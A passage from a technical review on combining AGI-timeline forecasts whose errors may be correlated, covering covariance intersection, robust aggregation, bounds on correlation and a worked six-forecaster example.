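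The need to raise money gives AI companies another reason to agree with optimistic forecasts. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Perhaps the companies sponsored research on better drugs. But if their reports would have been favourable regardless of how well the drugs worked, they are no more informative than the opinions of the guru's followers, even if nobody copied anybody. The same would be true of forecasts from company heads who would predict early AGI whatever they saw in their laboratories.

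RAND's claim therefore holds up best as a claim about how forecasters interpret the evidence. Because people using different methods all took recent progress as a reason to expect AGI sooner, it is less likely that any one method misread it. Their agreement is much weaker evidence that progress is a good guide to when AGI will arrive. RAND's proposal to test the influential models adversarially and compare their predictions with outcomes would address that doubt more directly than another survey.

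The way the review was written illustrates the difference. Language models from three companies drafted most of the text, and the human authors watched for blind spots that the models might share. Each of the four authors then independently checked every reference. Checking references this way is good for finding a misquoted date or a paper that doesn't exist, but it can't reveal an error in a forecast that the review quotes correctly.

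## Pooling when the dependence is unknown

Coding forecasts by source can leave $\rho$ anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.8, and many poolers won't have published rationales to code. They can instead use a rule that works tolerably well whatever the dependence is, and both engineers and economists have developed such rules. Each rule comes with a guarantee, such as never overstating the pool's precision, but loses accuracy if the forecasts are independent.

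### Averaging precisions

Engineers face double counting in sensor networks. If one sensor sends its estimate to a second and later receives the second's estimate, it gets back some of its own data. Keeping a record of everything the sensors have exchanged soon becomes impractical. In 1997, Julier and Uhlmann proposed *covariance intersection*, which doesn't need that record.

The method uses *precision*, which is 1 divided by the error variance. If two forecasts are independent, the pooler adds their precisions. Covariance intersection averages them instead, with weights that sum to one:

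$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \frac{w}{\sigma_1^2} + \frac{1-w}{\sigma_2^2}, \qquad x = \sigma^2\left(\frac{w\,x_1}{\sigma_1^2} + \frac{(1-w)\,x_2}{\sigma_2^2}\right).$$

Here $x$ is the pooled forecast, $\sigma^2$ is the variance the pooler reports, and $w$ is any number from 0 to 1. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so the pooler never reports more precision than the most precise single forecast has.

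Suppose Ben's median is 20 years until AGI, with a standard deviation of 0.8 in log-years, and Carla's is 8 years, with a standard deviation of 0.6. Their precisions are 1.56 and 2.78. Adding the precisions gives a standard deviation of 0.48. Averaging them equally gives 0.68, which is wider than Carla's own 0.6. The pooler gets the highest precision by setting $w = 0$, which drops Ben's forecast and leaves Carla's unchanged. If both forecasts had a variance of 1, as in an example from *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026), the reported variance would stay at 1 for any $w$, whereas assuming independence would halve it.

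In return, the reported variance is never too small, whatever the correlation. According to *State Estimation* (2026), this holds for every $w$ from 0 to 1. With equal weights on the precisions, the pooled forecast is 36% Ben's and 64% Carla's. The standard deviation of its error is largest if their errors are perfectly correlated, when it is 0.36 × 0.8 + 0.64 × 0.6 = 0.672, still below the 0.679 that the pooler reports.

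The guarantee holds only if no individual forecast understates its own error, as *Collaborative Bearing Estimation Using Set Membership Methods* (2023) explains. It is doubtful that AGI forecasts meet this condition. Worse, a pooler who chooses $w$ to maximize precision will always pick the forecaster who gives the narrowest range, so one overconfident person could determine the whole pool.

*Covariance union* requires only that at least one of the forecasts not understate its error. The pooler widens each forecast until it covers the pooled median as well as its own, then reports the larger of the two variances. For Ben and Carla, this gives a median of 14.7 years and a standard deviation of 0.86, which is larger than either forecast's. *Arithmetic Average Density Fusion* (2021) places the ordinary average of distributions between covariance intersection and covariance union. An equal average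 of Ben's and Carla's forecasts has a standard deviation of 0.84. So the plain averages often used for AGI forecasts give some protection against one overconfident forecaster.

Covariance intersection is also closely related to the *logarithmic pool*, which multiplies the distributions after raising each to the power of its weight:

$$p(\theta) \propto p_1(\theta)^{w}\,p_2(\theta)^{1-w}.$$

*Fusion of Probability Density Functions* explains that, for normal distributions, log-linear pooling with weights that sum to one gives the same mean and variance as covariance intersection. For a yes-or-no question with equal weights, the pooled odds are the geometric mean of the forecasters' odds.

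Covariance intersection is more useful when forecasters are precise about different quantities. Suppose Ben forecasts the time until the Automated Coder with a standard deviation of 0.3 and the further time until AGI with a standard deviation of 0.9, while Carla's are reversed. If each person's two errors are uncorrelated, equal weights give a standard deviation of 0.40 for both quantities, whatever the correlation between Ben's and Carla's errors.

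Engineers still disagree about whether the method is too cautious. *Conservative fusion of unbiased partial state estimates* (2025) defends it as optimal for unbiased estimates that each cover part of a problem. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Robust Fusion and Kalman Filtering Under Unknown Correlations* (2016) objects that its bound can be very conservative, and that there is no correlation for which its answer is the maximum-likelihood estimate. The 2016 paper instead proposes finding the worst possible correlation and using the best estimate for that. Noack, Sijs and Hanebeck develop another less conservative method in *Inverse Covariance Intersection*.

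### Regret when the pooler sees only the forecasts

*Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky, 2017) studies how far a pooler's answer to a yes-or-no question can fall short of the best possible one. The experts share a prior, each sees some private evidence, and each reports the probability that Bayes' rule gives. The pooler sees only these probabilities, doesn't know the prior, and has no record of the experts' past forecasts.

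The benchmark is an imaginary forecaster who knows the prior, sees all the evidence and knows how the pieces are related. The pooler's *regret* is the expected squared difference between its probability and this forecaster's, in the permitted situation where that difference is largest.

| What the pooler knows | Rule | Regret | Typical gap, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about how the evidence is related | Always say 50% | 0.25 | 50 |
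| One of two experts has seen everything the other has | Plain average | 0.0625 | 25 |
| The same | Precision weights | 0.0225 | 15 |
| Two experts' evidence is conditionally independent | Guess the prior from the forecasts | 0.0260 | 16 |

No rule can beat 0.25 in the first row, because two pieces of evidence can reveal the answer together even when each is worthless alone. The two random bits in Neyman and Roughgarden's example are such a case.

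In the second and third rows, the pooler doesn't know which expert is better informed. Taking the more extreme forecast has a regret of at least 0.0714, which is worse than averaging the forecasts. The best rule weights each forecast $p$ by $1/[p(1-p)]$, which moderately favours the more extreme one. If the forecasts differ by more than 40 percentage points, the rule uses the square roots of these weights instead.

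For conditionally independent evidence, a pooler who knew the prior could use the product rule. Arieli and colleagues use the average of the two forecasts as a guess at the prior. If $\bar{O}$ is the odds of that average, the pooled odds are

$$O = \frac{O_1\,O_2}{\bar{O}}.$$

Forecasts of 70% and 90% average 80%, so the pooled odds are (7/3 × 9)/4 = 5.25, or 84%. Precision weights also give 84%, and the two rules are algebraically identical whenever the forecasts are within 40 points of each other. A pooler with two such forecasts therefore needn't decide whether one expert knows everything the other knows or they know separate things. If both experts say 70%, the pool stays at 70%, so exact agreement doesn't make the pooled forecast more extreme.

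This result doesn't extend to crowds. For many experts with independent evidence of the same kind, Arieli and colleagues prove that regret approaches 0.25 as the crowd grows, so in the worst case no rule does much better than always saying 50%. Suppose three-quarters of a huge crowd say 75% and the rest say 25%. This split can occur when the answer is yes if the prior was 50%, but also when the answer is no if the prior was 70%.

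The unknown prior is again the obstacle. The bound is also weak for crowds of realistic size. With $n$ experts, regret is at least $0.25 - 3\sqrt{\log n/n}$, which is close to zero even with a thousand experts.

*Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) extends the problem to cases where the pooler doesn't know the set of possible states, and shows that earlier rules can do poorly there.

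Like Dietrich's rule, the regret figures apply only when experts differ in what they have seen, not in how they interpret it.

### A stated limit on the dependence

Often a pooler can't say how dependent the forecasts are but can rule out the extremes. Similarly, the rating agency Moody's acknowledged that it couldn't measure the correlation between mortgage defaults without meaningful default data, so its analysts ran many scenarios. Levy and Razin, in *Combining Forecasts in the Presence of Ambiguity over Correlation Structures*, work out the range of conclusions such scenarios allow.

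In their model, the pooler knows the prior and sees each forecast, which is a correct Bayesian response to that forecaster's evidence. For every possible answer and every combination of evidence, the ratio of the combination's probability given that answer to what it would be under conditional independence must lie between $1/a$ and $a$. At $a = 1$, the evidence is conditionally independent, and larger values allow more dependence.

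For a yes-or-no question, the pooled odds can then range from the product rule's odds divided by $a^2$ to those odds multiplied by $a^2$. Two forecasts of 70% with a 50% prior give 84% under the product rule. If $a = 1.5$, the range is 71% to 92%. The range extends above 84% because the limit also allows evidence that is worth more together than separately.

The range can be misleadingly narrow when there are many forecasts. With five forecasts of 70% and the same $a$, it runs only from 96.8% to 99.4%. If all five forecasters copied one report, the right answer is 70%, and $a$ would have to be at least 5.4 for the range to include it. Levy and Razin point out that when the product rule gives a very confident answer, someone who allows for moderate correlation behaves almost as if they had ignored it. A pooler should therefore raise $a$ as the number of related forecasts grows.

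Levy and Razin (2021) offer a different approach, in which the pooler assumes the pattern of dependence that makes the observed forecasts most likely. This gives a single answer instead of a range, but it doesn't protect the pooler if the actual pattern is different.

### Following one source

de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2021), in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, ask what someone should do, instead of what they should believe. Their decision maker knows the prior and how reliable each source is individually, but considers any correlation possible. The aim is to choose a strategy, before seeing the evidence, with the highest expected payoff under the worst correlation.

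If there are two possible states of the world and two possible actions, the answer is to use only the best source.

In their example, a patient is equally likely to have Covid or flu. A treatment is worth 30 if it's Covid and −20 if it's flu. Coughing occurs in 90% of Covid patients and 50% of flu patients, while fever occurs in 50% and 90%. Treating everyone who coughs has an expected value of 8.5, and treating everyone without a fever has one of 6.5. The table compares these with two rules that use both symptoms:

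| Whom to treat | Value if symptoms are independent | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who cough | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Patients without a fever | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Patients who cough and have no fever | 6.25 | 5 |
| Patients who cough or have no fever | 8.75 | 7.5 |

The last rule gains 0.25 if the symptoms are independent given the disease, and can lose 1 if they aren't.

An AGI decision can have the same form. A foundation might consider a ten-year research programme that is worthwhile only if AGI takes longer than ten years. If the foundation knows nothing about how its advisers' evidence is related and wants the best guarantee, it should follow only the adviser who is most useful for that decision.

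More than one source can be useful when there are more options. With two states and $k$ actions, the decision maker needs at most $k-1$ sources. If a second treatment is worth −20 for Covid and 30 for flu, basing both decisions on one symptom guarantees 15, while using coughing for the first treatment and fever for the second guarantees 17. With three or more states, several sources can be useful even for a choice between two actions.

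Some further results from the paper bear directly on AGI forecasts:

- Knowing that a common origin is the only cause of the correlation doesn't rule out any correlation. A pooler who knows that everyone read the same reports, but not how much they relied on them, has gained nothing.
- Seeing the sources' probabilities instead of their raw evidence doesn't lower the guaranteed payoff.
- In a problem with two states, if every source alone would recommend the same action, there is a best strategy that takes it.
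- If the decision maker knows how the sources within separate groups depend on one another, each group can count as one source. This doesn't work when groups overlap.

de Oliveira and colleagues also describe a 2025 result by Arieli and three co-authors. If the sources are equally good, following one chosen at random gives the best guarantee, whether the aim is to maximize the worst payoff or minimize regret.

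This theory is hard to apply to AGI mainly because it is hard to identify the best source. With two states and two actions, the decision maker needs only a range for each source's reliability and can choose the source with the best guaranteed value. But nobody has a good range for a forecaster's reliability about AGI. The theory also has the decision maker choose a strategy before seeing the forecasts, like a health agency writing guidelines. People pooling AGI forecasts usually have the forecasts already, and de Oliveira and colleagues think Levy and Razin's approach may fit such one-off problems better.

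### Three practical rules applied to six forecasts

People who pool AGI forecasts need easier methods. They can give each cluster of related forecasters one vote, report the pooled forecast for several values of $\rho$, or leave out one shared source at a time and see how it changes the pooled forecast.

Suppose six forecasters give these medians for the number of years until AGI. Each has also said what their own median would have been without METR's chart and without Cotra's compute-anchor report.

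| Forecaster | Main source | Median | Without METR's chart | Without the compute-anchor report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | METR's chart | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| B | METR's chart | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| C | METR's chart | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| D | Compute-anchor report | 15 | 18 | 12 |
| E | Compute-anchor report | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| F | History of AI research | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Each forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of 0.8 in log-years. Every pool below is a plain average in log-years, except for the cluster votes. The clusters group forecasters by the "main source" column, and each cluster counts as one forecast with a standard deviation of 0.8, however many people it contains.

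| Pool | Median, years | 90% interval, years |
|---|---|---|
| Treated as independent | 11.1 | 6.5–19 |
| ρ = 0.4 | 11.1 | 4.4–28 |
| ρ = 0.6 | 11.1 | 3.8–33 |
| ρ = 0.8 | 11.1 | 3.3–37 |
| One vote per cluster, clusters independent | 14.6 | 6.8–31 |
| One vote per cluster, clusters correlated at 0.4 | 14.6 | 5.3–40 |
| Without METR's chart, ρ = 0.6 | 15.1 | 5.1–44 |
| Without the compute-anchor report, ρ = 0.6 | 10.8 | 3.7–32 |
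| Covariance intersection, equal weights | 11.1 | 3.0–41 |

Changing $\rho$ affects only the width here, because the weights stay equal. The first row ignores positive correlation, which *On the uncertainty of a combined forecast* warns against. Reporting the next three rows together lets readers choose the value of $\rho$ they find believable, but it doesn't correct for counting METR's chart three times.

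Cluster voting reduces the chart's share of the weight from a half to a third and moves the median from late 2037 to 2041. The theorem about separate groups gives some support for treating a cluster as one source, but none for averaging the clusters. The result also depends on how the pooler draws the boundaries. D used METR's chart a little, and moving D into that cluster would raise the pooled median to 2043, 16.5 years from October 2026. The median would rise because E would be left alone with a full vote, even though the chart's users expect AGI soonest. F has as much influence as A, B and C combined, and would have it even with no good evidence. That much influence is reasonable only if F's forecast is about as good as theirs.

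Leaving out one source at a time avoids the need to draw boundaries. Removing METR's chart moves the median by four years. Removing the compute-anchor report moves it by only a few months, because D and E change their forecasts in opposite directions. For simplicity, the calculation keeps the standard deviation and $\rho$ unchanged, although losing a source should raise the standard deviation and lower $\rho$.

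This check shows how much the pool depends on a source, but it doesn't correct for double counting. If METR's chart is the best evidence available, a pool without it is worse. The check also requires forecasters to imagine what they would have believed without something they have read, which may be hard. If they won't answer, the pooler can drop everyone who relied mainly on the chart, but that also throws away A's, B's and C's other evidence and gives 20.8 years instead of 15.1.

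Covariance intersection gives the widest interval relative to its median. It also leaves the median undetermined, because all six forecasts have the same stated precision and every set of weights gives the same reported variance. The pooler could defend any median from 5 to 30 years. Following one forecaster at random has the same problem.

### Recovering some of the lost information

One objection to worst-case rules is that they discard real information to guard against correlations that hardly anyone believes in. *State Estimation* makes this objection to covariance intersection, saying that the method treats all the data as totally correlated and so can't use any independent information. For example, if Ben studies chips and Carla studies economic history, it seems absurd to drop Ben's forecast completely.

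A pooler who can defend an upper limit on $\rho$ can recover some of that information. *Revisiting Split Covariance Intersection* (2025) defines a conservative bound as one that holds for every covariance matrix in an admissible set. A limit on $\rho$ rules out some of those matrices, which can tighten the best such bound but never loosen it.

Ben and Carla's standard deviations were 0.8 and 0.6. With any positive weights, the variance of their pooled forecast rises with $\rho$, so the pooler can use the weights that are best at the limit:

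| Upper limit on ρ | Weight on Ben | Guaranteed standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 or higher | 0% | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 23% | 0.58 |
| 0.2 | 33% | 0.52 |
| 0 | 36% | 0.48 |

A limit of 0.5 recovers little, and a limit of 0.75 recovers nothing. A limit helps more when there are more forecasters. For A to F, the standard deviation is 0.80 with no limit and 0.33 under independence. A limit of 0.8 recovers about 15% of that difference, and a limit of 0.4 recovers about half.

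But the guarantee can fail if the limit is set too low. Before the 2016 US presidential election, Nate Silver of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight calculated that treating polling errors in different states as independent would put Hillary Clinton's chance of winning at 99.8%, and she lost. The limit should therefore be based on evidence like that in the previous sections, such as coded sources or errors on related questions, and set on the high side.

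Assuming an upper limit on the correlation is better than assuming independence, even if the limit is too low. If the true correlation among the six forecasters is 0.8 and the pooler has assumed at most 0.4, the nominal 90% interval has about an 80% chance of containing the true date, compared with 54% for the interval that assumes independence.
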